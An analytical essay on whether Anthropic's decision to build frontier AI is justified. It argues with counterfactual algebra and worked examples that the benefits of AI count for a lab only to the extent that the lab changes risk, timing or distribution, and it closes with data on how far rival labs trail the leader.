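# The Benefits of Advanced AI and One Lab's Decision to Build It

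## The case labs make for building, and the three questions it runs together

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, analyse a contract or plan a laboratory experiment, unlike a program that does one job, such as reading number plates. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some people at these companies warn that the technology could end in catastrophe, which here means human extinction or any comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

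A safety-focused lab is a company that builds frontier AI and says that reducing AI's dangers is one of its main purposes. Anthropic is the best-known example. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, and it calls itself an "AI safety and research company". Its main product is a family of models named Claude. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of American company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' financial interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board.

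In the same filing, the company gives investors an unusual warning that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The share sale in November 2026 still raised $81.3 billion, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

### Why a company that warns of catastrophe also builds

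Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues give Anthropic's shortest case for building advanced AI in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude and is used in its training. They concede that Anthropic's position is peculiar, since it believes AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history yet develops it. They deny that this is a contradiction and call it "a calculated bet". They argue that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", labs that put safety first should be among the leaders, because staying out would "cede that ground" to developers who care less about safety.

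Later in the document, Askell and colleagues describe the bet less confidently. They write that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic is betting that, in a world that falls short of that, taking part and trying to shape the outcome is better than abstaining.

The case for building also includes a much more hopeful argument than the bet. Askell and colleagues expect that many copies of Claude, working on their own, could compress decades of scientific progress into a few years. They mention experiments to defeat ancient diseases, new treatments for mental illness, and economic growth that could lift billions out of poverty.

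Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opens *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by explaining why he has worked on AI for twelve years. He believes AI could "cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", speed up economic growth and bring a renaissance of democracy. He adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He then turns to dangers including loss of control of AI systems and AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and describes the dilemma his company has faced since its founding. Not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits" or hands AI to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" is to build carefully, succeed commercially and make safety something AI companies compete on, which Amodei calls a race to the top.

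In this argument, the same capabilities create both the benefits and the dangers of advanced AI. *The Adolescence of Technology* defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a country could run a great many drug trials, but it could also pursue its own aims or serve a dictator. Amodei thinks a competent security adviser would call its sudden appearance perhaps the gravest threat in a century. He thinks the odds of coming through are good, and expects a "hugely better world" afterwards.

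In his sentence about not building advanced AI, Amodei does not specify who would hold back. If nobody on Earth built it, humanity would go without its benefits. If the democracies stopped and authoritarian states carried on, those states would end up with the technology. But if Anthropic alone had stayed out, neither result would follow, at least not directly, because OpenAI, Google and others would still have been at work in democratic countries. Amodei himself writes elsewhere of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. The two bad outcomes he describes would result from choices by whole countries or the whole species, but they are meant to explain one company's decision.

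### Three questions

Much of the trouble comes from treating the following as a single question.

- Would advanced AI be good for humanity?
- Should humanity build it, and if so when?
- Should this particular lab build it?

Whether advanced AI would be good depends partly on forecasts and partly on values. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, asks whether a cure for cancer would make up for everything else AI brings, and whether people would want to live with an AI powerful enough to find one. Someone could accept every medical forecast in Amodei's essay and still hesitate over these questions.

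Whether and when humanity should build advanced AI is a question about collective choice, and a favourable view of the benefits does not settle it. Between 2023 and September 2026, Amodei came to see more value in slowing AI down, though his estimate of the benefits did not shrink. He thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By September 2026 he thought that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He now argues for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up.

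Critics also object to who gets to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers Amodei that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", since regulation shapes which uses of a technology are profitable, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects more bluntly that "No one voted for this". Lovely also quotes Amodei's reply to the general charge, which is that he has always wanted legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. DMNews makes a related complaint about the share sale, that securities law requires a company to warn the people buying its shares but nobody asked everyone else. These are serious objections to the way the world is building AI, but they do not by themselves settle what a company should do while governments let its competitors carry on. Nor would Anthropic answer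 Lovely's objection by showing that it is more careful than every rival, because the objection is not about which company should build AI.

Whether a particular lab should build advanced AI is a narrower question than whether advanced AI would be beneficial. Suppose everyone agrees that an AI able to cure Alzheimer's disease would be a blessing, and that four companies are on course to build one by 2032. A fifth company is deciding whether to join them. It can't decide based on the value of the cure, because patients will get the cure either way. It needs to know whether its entry would bring the cure forward, say to 2031, or would push the other four to skip safety tests in order to keep up.

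Other combinations of answers are possible too. Askell and colleagues are enthusiastic about what AI could do and think a wiser civilization would be building it differently, but they still support Anthropic's taking part. A person could just as consistently think that humanity should build advanced AI soon and that one more well-funded developer makes the result more dangerous.

### Counterfactuals and marginal effects

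Two terms help separate the question about the lab from the other questions. The counterfactual is what would have happened if the lab had not taken part. The lab's marginal effect is the difference between that and what happens when it does take part.

Suppose a town has one bakery, which sells 1,000 loaves a day. A second bakery opens and sells 400, but 350 of those go to customers who used to buy from the first bakery, which now sells 650. The second bakery's owner could correctly say that she supplies the town with 400 loaves a day. But the town's total has risen only from 1,000 to 1,050, so her bakery's marginal effect on the supply of bread is 50 loaves. The counterfactual is the town with its original bakery, not a town without bread. The owner could also correctly say that bread keeps people alive, but that wouldn't show whether the town needed a second bakery.

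The second bakery's marginal effect includes more than the 50 loaves. The first bakery may respond to competition by opening on Sundays, or by cleaning its ovens less often to save money, and either change is part of the second bakery's effect even though it doesn't appear in its sales. The second bakery may also give credit to households that the first always turned away. And if the first bakery was going to buy another oven next spring and meet the extra demand itself, the 50 loaves count only until spring. A marginal effect can therefore be much smaller than a firm's output, or larger, or negative.

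For an AI lab, the corresponding items are its effects on the probability of catastrophe, when advanced AI and its benefits arrive, and who receives those benefits and on what terms. Amodei's remark about his father is about timing. The few years between a death and a cure matter a great deal to the family, and they bear on Anthropic's decision to the extent that Anthropic changes when those benefits arrive.

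Even in the bakery case, nobody can observe the town as it would have been without the second bakery. But the council can at least look at last year's sales or at a similar town nearby. AI has only one history, so an estimate of what a lab changes has to rest on weaker evidence. For example, rival companies may have adopted a safety practice soon after the lab did, but they might have adopted it anyway.

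### The reasons that benefits tend to replace

From early on, Anthropic has given reasons besides cures for building advanced AI, and most of them are claims about the difference the company makes.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that serious safety research needs access to frontier models, because many of the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It concluded that the research needs an institution that can both handle such models and put safety first. Anthropic acknowledged in the same post that research done for the sake of safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Askell and colleagues add that revenue from Claude pays for research at the frontier and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms.

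Amodei (2026) stated the central reason most directly in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He recalls that the founders thought a company run in the right way could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. The claim may be false, but it is the right kind of claim for a company deciding whether to build, because it compares the risk with and without the company.

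Some critics argue with it on the same ground. CA23 (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's strategy "deeply flawed" in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, and describes it as racing to the most capable AI the company thinks it can control, then using its lead for safety research. But CA23 also credits Anthropic with having "probably counterfactually improved some of the safety practices of its competitors". This dispute does not involve the size of AI's benefits. CA23 also doubts that Anthropic will have much of a lead, perhaps less than a month. That objection concerns the size of the marginal effect, and evidence could in principle settle it.

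The confusion begins when people use the benefits in place of these other reasons. Amodei's reasons for considering a halt to AI development undesirable include the great benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states getting there first, and his belief that safe AI is possible. (If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop.) The benefits count against a halt by everyone, which would delay or forfeit them. A reader can then, without noticing, also count them as a reason for Anthropic to be one of the builders, which is a separate question. This is an easy mistake to make because cures are vivid and few people oppose them, while an estimate of how much one company lowers the risk of catastrophe is uncertain and open to dispute.

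In 2023 Anthropic sketched a range of scenarios for how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic ones, existing techniques are nearly sufficient and catastrophe is unlikely whoever builds the technology. Humanity is surest of getting the benefits in these scenarios, yet Anthropic wrote that in them "the stakes of anything Anthropic does are (fortunately) much lower". It expected that its work would still speed up beneficial uses, but that it would contribute most in the intermediate scenarios, where disaster is plausible and careful work might prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, where safety is essentially unsolvable, it thought that nobody should build very advanced AI and that its own job would be to sound the alarm.

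Amodei drew a similar line in 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay almost entirely about AI's benefits. He explained that he and his company had written much more about risks because he thought market forces would bring many of the benefits, though not all, more or less inevitably, whereas people's actions could greatly change how likely the risks were.

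## Why a large benefit does not by itself justify taking part

If market forces would bring many of AI's benefits anyway, as Amodei wrote in 2024, then those benefits can't be the reason his company should build AI. People still defend AI labs by pointing to the diseases that AI could cure. Step by step, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. If the development of advanced AI goes well, it will bring enormous benefits.
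2. It is likely enough to go well that the benefits outweigh the danger.
3. So advanced AI is worth building.
4. This lab is able to help build it.
5. So this lab should take part.

Amodei doesn't make exactly this argument, and Anthropic's main claim is instead that the company lowers the overall risk. But a reader could easily take the five-step argument away from his essays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds it frustrating that the essays open "with stories about AI's great potential", and complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

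Steps 1 to 3 are about advanced AI, but step 5 is about one company. To connect them, the argument must also assume that the benefits depend on this lab, a premise people tend to leave out. If that premise is false, the lab is like a fifth company considering whether to join four others that are already on course to cure Alzheimer's disease. The cure would then count in favour of AI but not in favour of the lab.

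The missing premise is that the benefits depend on the lab taking part. The strongest version says there would be no advanced AI without the lab, which is hard to believe of any single company today, when Amodei himself speaks of a sizable number of actors able to build it. A weaker version says the benefits would come anyway, but later, for fewer people, or on worse terms. This is much more plausible, though how far rivals would fill the gap is an empirical question. It also supports a weaker conclusion, because a lab that brings a cure forward by three months can take credit only for people having it three months earlier.

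Governments face the same problem when they decide whether to pay for a road or a hospital. *The Green Book* (2026) is the UK government's guidance on weighing the costs, benefits and risks of its options. As the magazine Prospect explains, the cost-benefit part of the method measures what an intervention is worth to society "compared to continuing with business as usual". For an AI lab deciding whether to take part, business as usual is a world in which its competitors carry on building AI.

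### The gain from taking part

Simple algebra shows where the missing premise fits. Let p0 be the probability of catastrophe if the lab stays out, and p1 the probability if it takes part. Let B0 be the benefits of advanced AI if all goes well without the lab, and B1 the benefits if all goes well with it. Let C be the loss from a catastrophe, not counting the benefits that would never come. C includes the lives of people alive today and everything else humanity already has. A world that carries on as it is, without advanced AI, has a value of zero.

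If the lab stays out, the expected value of the future is the benefits multiplied by the chance of getting them, minus the loss multiplied by the chance of catastrophe:

value without the lab = (1 − p0) × B0 − p0 × C

If it takes part, the same reasoning gives:

value with the lab = (1 − p1) × B1 − p1 × C

The gain from taking part is the value with the lab minus the value without it. To simplify the subtraction, think of B1 as B0 plus whatever the lab adds, which is B1 − B0. The terms containing B0 alone then combine into (p0 − p1) × B0, and the terms containing C combine into (p0 − p1) × C. The result is:

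gain = (p0 − p1)(B0 + C) + (1 − p1)(B1 − B0)

The left-hand product is the value of the lab's risk effect, meaning its effect on the probability of catastrophe. Preventing a catastrophe saves what people already have and the benefits that would have followed, so the change in probability multiplies the sum of B0 and C. The right-hand product is the value of any improvement in the benefits. People enjoy that improvement only if there is no catastrophe, so 1 − p1 multiplies it.

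B1 − B0 is the sum of two effects a lab can have on the benefits. The timing effect is the value of having them arrive sooner. The distribution effect is the value of changing who receives them, who controls the systems, and on what terms. Either effect can be negative. A lab whose success led the whole industry to reserve its best models for a few rich customers would have a negative distribution effect, even if it also made those models available a year sooner.

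Now suppose the lab changes nothing, so p1 equals p0 and B1 equals B0. Both products are then zero. They are still zero if B0 is a hundred times larger, because the size of the benefits affects the gain only if the lab changes something.

The original five steps work as they stand in one situation, when nobody else would ever build advanced AI. Without the lab, there would then be no danger or benefit from it, so p0 and B0 are both zero. The gain is (1 − p1) × B1 − p1 × C, which is the weighing of AI's benefits against its dangers in step 2. This is the right calculation for a lab without rivals and for humanity as a whole.

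Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does this calculation for humanity, counting only the interests of people alive today. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom estimates that the average person has about 40 years left without it. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence at once has a probability x of killing everybody, it gives people more expected life than never launching it when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would lengthen the remaining 40 years only to 60, the cut-off falls to about a third. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery, and then asks how long the patient should wait for a safer operation.

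A single company can't use this threshold to justify taking part. Suppose the risk is 10% without the lab and 11% with it, and the lab's entry changes nothing else. The launch still passes Bostrom's test easily, because 11% is far below 97%, but the lab has cut everyone's expected remaining life from 1,260 years to 1,246. In the surgical analogy, the patient has already agreed to the operation and four surgeons are at work. A fifth who wants to join has to show that the patient is better off with five. Bostrom doesn't suggest otherwise, because his question is when humanity should launch.

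### A worked example

The numbers below are only illustrative, though a 10% risk is within the range that people in the field mention. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, who regards talk of existential risk as Anthropic's marketing, reports that its alignment lead Evan Hubinger put the risk above 10% within ten years. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.)

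Suppose the risk without the lab is 10%. Let one year of benefits be worth 1, and let B0 and C both be 100. The lab's entry brings advanced AI forward by three months, which raises the benefits to 100.25. It also makes the race a little more hurried, which raises the risk by 0.15 percentage points to 10.15%. The lab has no effect on distribution.

The extra risk reduces the expected benefit by 0.0015 × 200, or 0.3, and the earlier arrival adds 0.8985 × 0.25, or about 0.225. Taking part therefore produces a net loss of about 0.075, equivalent to roughly four weeks of benefits. The lab's supporters could still truthfully say that the future with the lab in it is worth 79.92 more than a future without advanced AI, but the future in which the lab stays out is worth 80 more.

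If the benefits are three times as large, so that B0 is 300 and a year is worth 3, and everything else stays the same, the expected loss from the extra risk is 0.0015 × 400, or 0.6. The three months are worth 0.8985 × 0.75, or about 0.674, so the net gain is about +0.074. Two people who agree about everything the lab changes can therefore disagree about whether it should exist, because one of them expects more from AI than the other. The size of the benefits can matter because it multiplies the lab's marginal effect, but if the lab had brought nothing forward, tripling the benefits would only have increased the expected loss from its extra risk.

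One way to see how much the size of the benefits matters is to calculate how much extra risk their arriving three months earlier would make up for. The table assumes that a year of benefits is always worth a hundredth of the total and that C stays at 100.

| Total benefit (B0) | Extra risk at which the gain is zero |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.112 percentage points |
| 300 | 0.168 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 0.204 percentage points |
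| 1,000,000 | 0.224 percentage points |

Multiplying the benefits by ten thousand only doubles the extra risk that a lab could justify, because a larger benefit makes three months of earlier arrival worth more but also makes a catastrophe destroy more. That risk can't exceed about 0.225 percentage points, which is three months as a share of a century (0.25%) multiplied by the roughly 90% chance that all goes well. If the lab's entry adds more risk than this, larger benefits increase the loss. For example, if entry raised the risk by 0.3 points, the loss would be about 0.38 with benefits of 100 and about 0.53 with benefits of 300.

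The result also depends on why someone thinks the benefits are large. In the table they grow because each year becomes better. If instead a year is still worth 1 but the good future lasts 10,000 years, arriving three months earlier would justify an extra risk of only about 0.002 percentage points, because the catastrophe would wipe out so many more years. Similarly, Bostrom cites his own 2003 result that even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk, if future generations count too, not only people now living.

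If the lab brought the benefits forward and also improved access for poorer countries, and the better access was worth 0.1, or about five weeks of benefits, the original loss would become a small gain of about 0.014. If the lab instead left timing and distribution alone and only cut the risk from 10% to 9%, the gain would be 0.01 × 200 = 2, or two years of benefits, which is more than 25 times the original loss. With numbers anything like these, Anthropic's claim to lower the risk matters far more to its case than any cure it might bring forward.

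The same claim is worth less, however, if the risk was small to begin with, because a lab can't remove more risk than there is. If the probability of catastrophe without the lab were 1%, then even a lab that eliminated the danger would gain no more than 2 by doing so. So8res (2026) writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans. The closest Amodei came to answering, according to So8res, was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If he meant that it would be low even without Anthropic, then on his view there is less that Anthropic could achieve by making AI safer.

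### The same world on both sides of the sum

AI companies do consider what would happen without them, most often when discussing the dangers of AI. So8res describes their leaders as admitting a sizable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, then offering the excuse that they can't stop its development but can pursue it more safely than their competitors.

Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who later helped write Claude's constitution, explains his move from a grant-making foundation to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*. He thinks advanced AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He does not believe that its "object-level benefits", such as medical and economic gains, currently justify any developer, including Anthropic, in taking that risk. He argues that the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that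 somebody else will develop superintelligence anyway, and adds that it is easy to give bad justifications of this kind.

But if somebody else will develop superintelligence anyway, they will presumably cure diseases with it too. A lab that excuses its share of the danger on the grounds that its rivals would carry on without it must make the same assumption when it counts the good it does. The next table shows what happens when it doesn't, using the first set of numbers from the worked example. There, the expected benefits are 90.07 with the lab and 90 without it, and the expected loss from catastrophe is 10.15 with the lab and 10 without it.

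| What the lab counts | Benefits | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the benefits and all the danger | 90.07 | 10.15 | +79.92 |
| All the benefits, only the danger it adds | 90.07 | 0.15 | +89.92 |
| Only the benefits it adds, all the danger | 0.07 | 10.15 | −10.08 |
| Only what it adds, on both sides | 0.07 | 0.15 | −0.08 |

A lab gets the most flattering result in the table if it counts all the benefits of advanced AI but only the danger it adds itself. Its critics sometimes make the opposite mistake, blaming it for all the danger while insisting that someone else would have produced its cures. The two sides' answers then differ by almost exactly 100 units, although the quantity they should be arguing about is less than a tenth of a unit.

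Symmetry allows a lab to discount the benefits and the danger by different fractions. A lab may believe that its rivals would deliver the same cures at the same time but be twice as likely to cause a catastrophe. If it cut the risk from 20% to 10% in this way, its gain would be 20, and its reasoning would be consistent. But it can't consistently assume that its rivals are sure to succeed when it estimates the danger and that they will fail when it estimates the chance of curing cancer.

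Game theory suggests one reason why a company so easily makes the lopsided calculation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which each player decides when to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. A catastrophe would hurt all the players, so it appears in every player's payoff. In the model, the catastrophe cancels out at the point where a player is indifferent between moving and waiting, so its size doesn't deter anyone from racing. The advantage of winning remains in the comparison because the losers don't get it.

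That advantage consists of private profit, prestige and influence. In September Karpf remarked that Anthropic, then preparing to sell shares, was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. A company comparing its own fortunes with and without taking part has good reason to count that advantage in full. But most of what patients gain doesn't depend on which company wins, so their gain cancels out of the comparison, much as the catastrophe does. The lopsided calculation may fairly describe a company's financial interests, but it can't serve as an argument about what is good for humanity.

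### Amodei on leverage

In his 2024 essay, Amodei gives four reasons why he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits. The first, under the heading "Maximize leverage", is about market forces. He also wanted to avoid sounding like a propagandist, the grandiosity of leaders who talk as if they were prophets, and the science-fiction tone that makes people take the subject less seriously.

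On leverage, he writes that the basic development of AI and "many (not all) of its benefits" seem inevitable, "unless the risks derail everything". But the risks "are not predetermined and our actions can greatly change their likelihood".

This fits the algebra closely. For the benefits that Amodei calls inevitable, B1 − B0 is close to zero. His exception, that the risks could derail everything, corresponds to the factor 1 − p1. He allows that not all the benefits are inevitable, so a lab could still make some difference to their timing or distribution. And if people's actions can greatly change the risks, p0 − p1 might be large. Someone who accepted the whole passage would expect most of a lab's value, if it had any, to come from making a catastrophe less likely.

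But Amodei offered the passage as a reason for choosing what to talk about. A journalist or professor with no connection to any AI company could follow the same advice and spend more time on the risks than on the cures. The passage becomes a reason for building frontier AI only if Anthropic's own actions can change the risks and building is one of the actions that lower them. Humanity as a whole may be able to change the risks even if a particular company can't.

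In November 2026, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and said that the question is also how to build it. He is surely right that the probability isn't fixed. If it were, a lab could justify itself only by its effects on timing and distribution. But the probability could also rise. Amodei grants that a company does more to raise its rivals' standards when it leads, and that leading "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad bargain, because a company that races towards superintelligence to raise standards causes its rivals to race too, and because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. The p1 in the formula is the probability that remains after both effects.

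The word "inevitable" also needs care. Amodei used it again in January 2026, when he described the passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". If AI is coming regardless, the lab can't be blamed for all of the danger or take credit for all of the benefit. But if Karpf is right that regulation can change AI's course, the risk and benefits in a world without the lab depend partly on laws that the lab could campaign for or against, so its lobbying should be counted along with its models. So8res makes a similar point on moral grounds, arguing that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence under bad circumstances has an even greater responsibility to change those circumstances.

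### Which world without the lab?

The formula treats "without the lab" as a single world, but someone has to decide what that world contains. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a history in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, never talked to Bostrom or to the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI. Some people blame Yudkowsky and his allies for helping to start the race to build AI. The essay replies that these critics assume AI companies would have cared about safety anyway. It argues that the leading companies' early interest in safety sped up progress but also had other effects. A critic who removes the acceleration from history but keeps the caution may be imagining a world that was never possible.

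Defenders of a lab can make a similar mistake if they ignore what all its staff would otherwise be doing. Carlsmith says he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that its staff might then be making OpenAI or Google more careful, or working for governments and non-profit groups. The more good they would do there, the lower the risk would be without Anthropic, and the less its existence has reduced that risk. Carlsmith also worries that Anthropic already attracts too much of the talent in AI safety.

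The comparison also depends on when the lab is assumed to be absent. In 2021 Anthropic's founders could have stayed at OpenAI or found other jobs. By September 2026, when Karpf judged that the company was winning the race, leaving would have been a very different choice. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out unilaterally and work only on advocacy, or on alignment research that it publishes. A large company that did this might influence governments in ways its seven founders could not have if they had never started it. Founding Anthropic could therefore have been a good decision even if continuing is a bad one, or the reverse, so each decision needs its own p0 and B0.

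### The objection that nobody can estimate these numbers

Many people distrust any argument that puts a probability on human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor call such figures speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They point out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasion. They object in particular to forecasts of rare or unique events in systems that are not purely physical. There is no record of past civilizations that built advanced AI, so nobody can use one to calculate how often it ends badly.

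The objection is a good reason not to base the decision to found a company on a number from the formula, such as −0.075. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on any estimate, because a lab that changes nothing produces no gain, whether the risk is 1% or 50% and whether AI's benefits are modest or immense.

The formula also depends much less on the overall level of risk than public arguments about that level suggest. In the worked example, with the same three months and the same 0.15 points of added risk, the gain is about −0.05 if the starting risk is 1% instead of 10%, and about −0.13 if it is 30%. People who disagree thirtyfold about how dangerous AI is would therefore still agree that this lab should stay out. Even exact published estimates wouldn't settle the matter. Hubinger's and Carlsmith's figures are estimates of p1, the risk in the actual world, which has Anthropic in it, and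 nobody could tell from p1 alone whether Anthropic had raised or lowered the risk.

In the worked example, the gain becomes a loss once the added risk passes 0.112 percentage points, and no forecasting method could detect so small a change in the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Carlsmith acknowledges this difficulty. He judges that Anthropic is good for the world on balance because it is unusually likely to do certain useful things, such as publishing evidence of dangerous behaviour in its own models, and he thinks these outweigh its part in speeding up the race. But he says he is less sure of this than he would like to be, and that uncertainty about whether an action helps or harms is normal in this field.

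His way of arguing is probably the best available. It replaces one unanswerable question about the probability of extinction with smaller ones about what a lab does and how others respond, such as whether rivals adopted a safety practice because the lab had, or released a model sooner because the lab had released one. The answers won't add up to a precise number, but they can make it more or less credible that a lab lowers the risk.

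When the numbers are uncertain, a lab still can't justify taking part by pointing to the size of the benefits. If nobody knows whether its entry makes a catastrophe more or less likely, its defenders don't know either. The benefits matter to the decision only where the lab changes the risk, the date the benefits arrive, or the terms on which they arrive. The date is the easiest of these to investigate, because anyone can use rival companies' public release dates to check how long a second company took to offer what the first one had.

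## Would the benefits arrive without this lab?

If a safety-focused lab did not build advanced AI, rival companies could provide the benefits it would have provided. How much the lab adds to AI's benefits depends on how fully and how soon rivals would do so.

Suppose a lab's AI would design a new antibiotic in March 2030. Substitution is full if, without the lab, a rival's AI would design an equally good drug in the same month for the same patients. It is delayed if the rival would take until September, leaving people who fell ill in the spring and summer without the drug. It is partial if the rival would design a drug for infections that American hospitals pay to treat, but nobody would design one for an infection that mostly kills people in poor countries.

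In the earlier algebra, full substitution makes B1 − B0 zero. Under delayed substitution, B1 − B0 is the value of having the antibiotic six months sooner, and under partial substitution it is the value of the drugs that would never have existed without the lab. A lab could face a mixture of these cases, since its rivals might match its translation software at once and its antibiotic after six months, but never produce its cheap malaria vaccine.

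### The argument that AI is coming anyway

Amodei made this argument in full in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He called the formula for building powerful AI "incredibly simple" and thought such AI emerges almost by itself from the right combination of data and computing power. If one company does not build it, he wrote, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody could force them to stop. He concluded that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable".

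Showing that one company is replaceable takes much less evidence than showing that a halt by all the democracies would be futile. A company is replaceable if another has similar staff and computers, whereas a halt would be futile only if authoritarian countries kept advancing without American chips or American models to learn from. A lab deciding whether to take part needs to show only that it is replaceable.

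The economic part of the argument is easy to believe. Roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone held back. Axios reported that American labs and policymakers fear handing the lead to China if they slow down alone. But players can escape the dilemma if they can make a binding agreement, so Amodei's argument depends heavily on his claim that nobody could enforce one.

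The argument is older than Anthropic. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world and the staff earning start-up-style pay. Musk replied that it was "Probably worth a conversation", and they later helped found OpenAI.

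Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI, and his lawyers quoted the email in their *First Amended Complaint* (2024) but left out the word "anyway", which appears in the full text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. That word expresses the idea that AI would be built regardless. Altman's email doesn't mention cures or economic growth, and his reason for building was that Google would otherwise get there first. Anthropic's claim to lower the risk is the same kind of reason.

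One of the critics' objections to the inevitability argument is that advanced AI may require scarce resources even if the method for building it is simple. Amodei himself wanted democracies to deny authoritarian countries chips and the equipment for making them, which he thought would slow those countries by a few years. Anthropic has likewise described the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial and urged them not to make it easier for China's ruling party to catch up. If export rules can hold a country back for years, politics strongly affects when advanced AI arrives and who controls it, even if somebody is sure to build it eventually.

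The Substack writer mtslive argues in *America First* that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model. In mtslive's view, people who say a global agreement is needed are assuming that China would overtake America if America slowed down alone. The forum post *I do not understand Dario's thought process or strategy really* adds that the argument about China works only if the path to more capable AI is straightforward.

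Mowshowitz complains that Amodei's January essay amounts to a commitment to racing because it tells readers that others will go ahead regardless. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he also points out that Amodei doesn't discuss building the capacity to slow AI down later if that becomes necessary. Elsewhere in his essay, Amodei distrusts confident predictions of doom because clean-sounding stories about AI so often turn out to be wrong. His confidence that no agreement to slow down could ever hold is therefore surprising, since that prediction is also a clean-sounding story.

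By September, Amodei was proposing something much closer to what he had ruled out in January. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, and governments to try to bring in authoritarian states. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, reports that Altman and Musk quickly backed him, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Endorsing an essay is easy. Still, the heads of companies that could replace one another were now saying that they should slow down together, and the companies as a group are not replaceable, even if any one of them is.

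### How closely rivals follow one another

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many tests into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and no model since has led for much more than three months. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the start of July 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

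Globaia, using the same index, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one lab to another. If both counts are right, a company overtook its own model in at least five of the 17 changes, and rivals typically took more than seven weeks to beat another lab's best model.

Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight and Chinese developers trail the leaders. Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download and run, while companies keep the parameters of closed models to themselves. In another issue of its newsletter, from June 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, a slightly larger gap than in October 2025. Its figures for Chinese developers come from its comparison of China and the United States and run only to December 2025.

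| Who follows whom | Typical gap | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Next record-setting model behind the current leader | About 7 weeks (median) | February 2024 to July 2026 |
| Best open-weight models behind the best closed models | About 4 months | Since January 2026 |
| Best Chinese models behind the best American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | 2023 to December 2025 |

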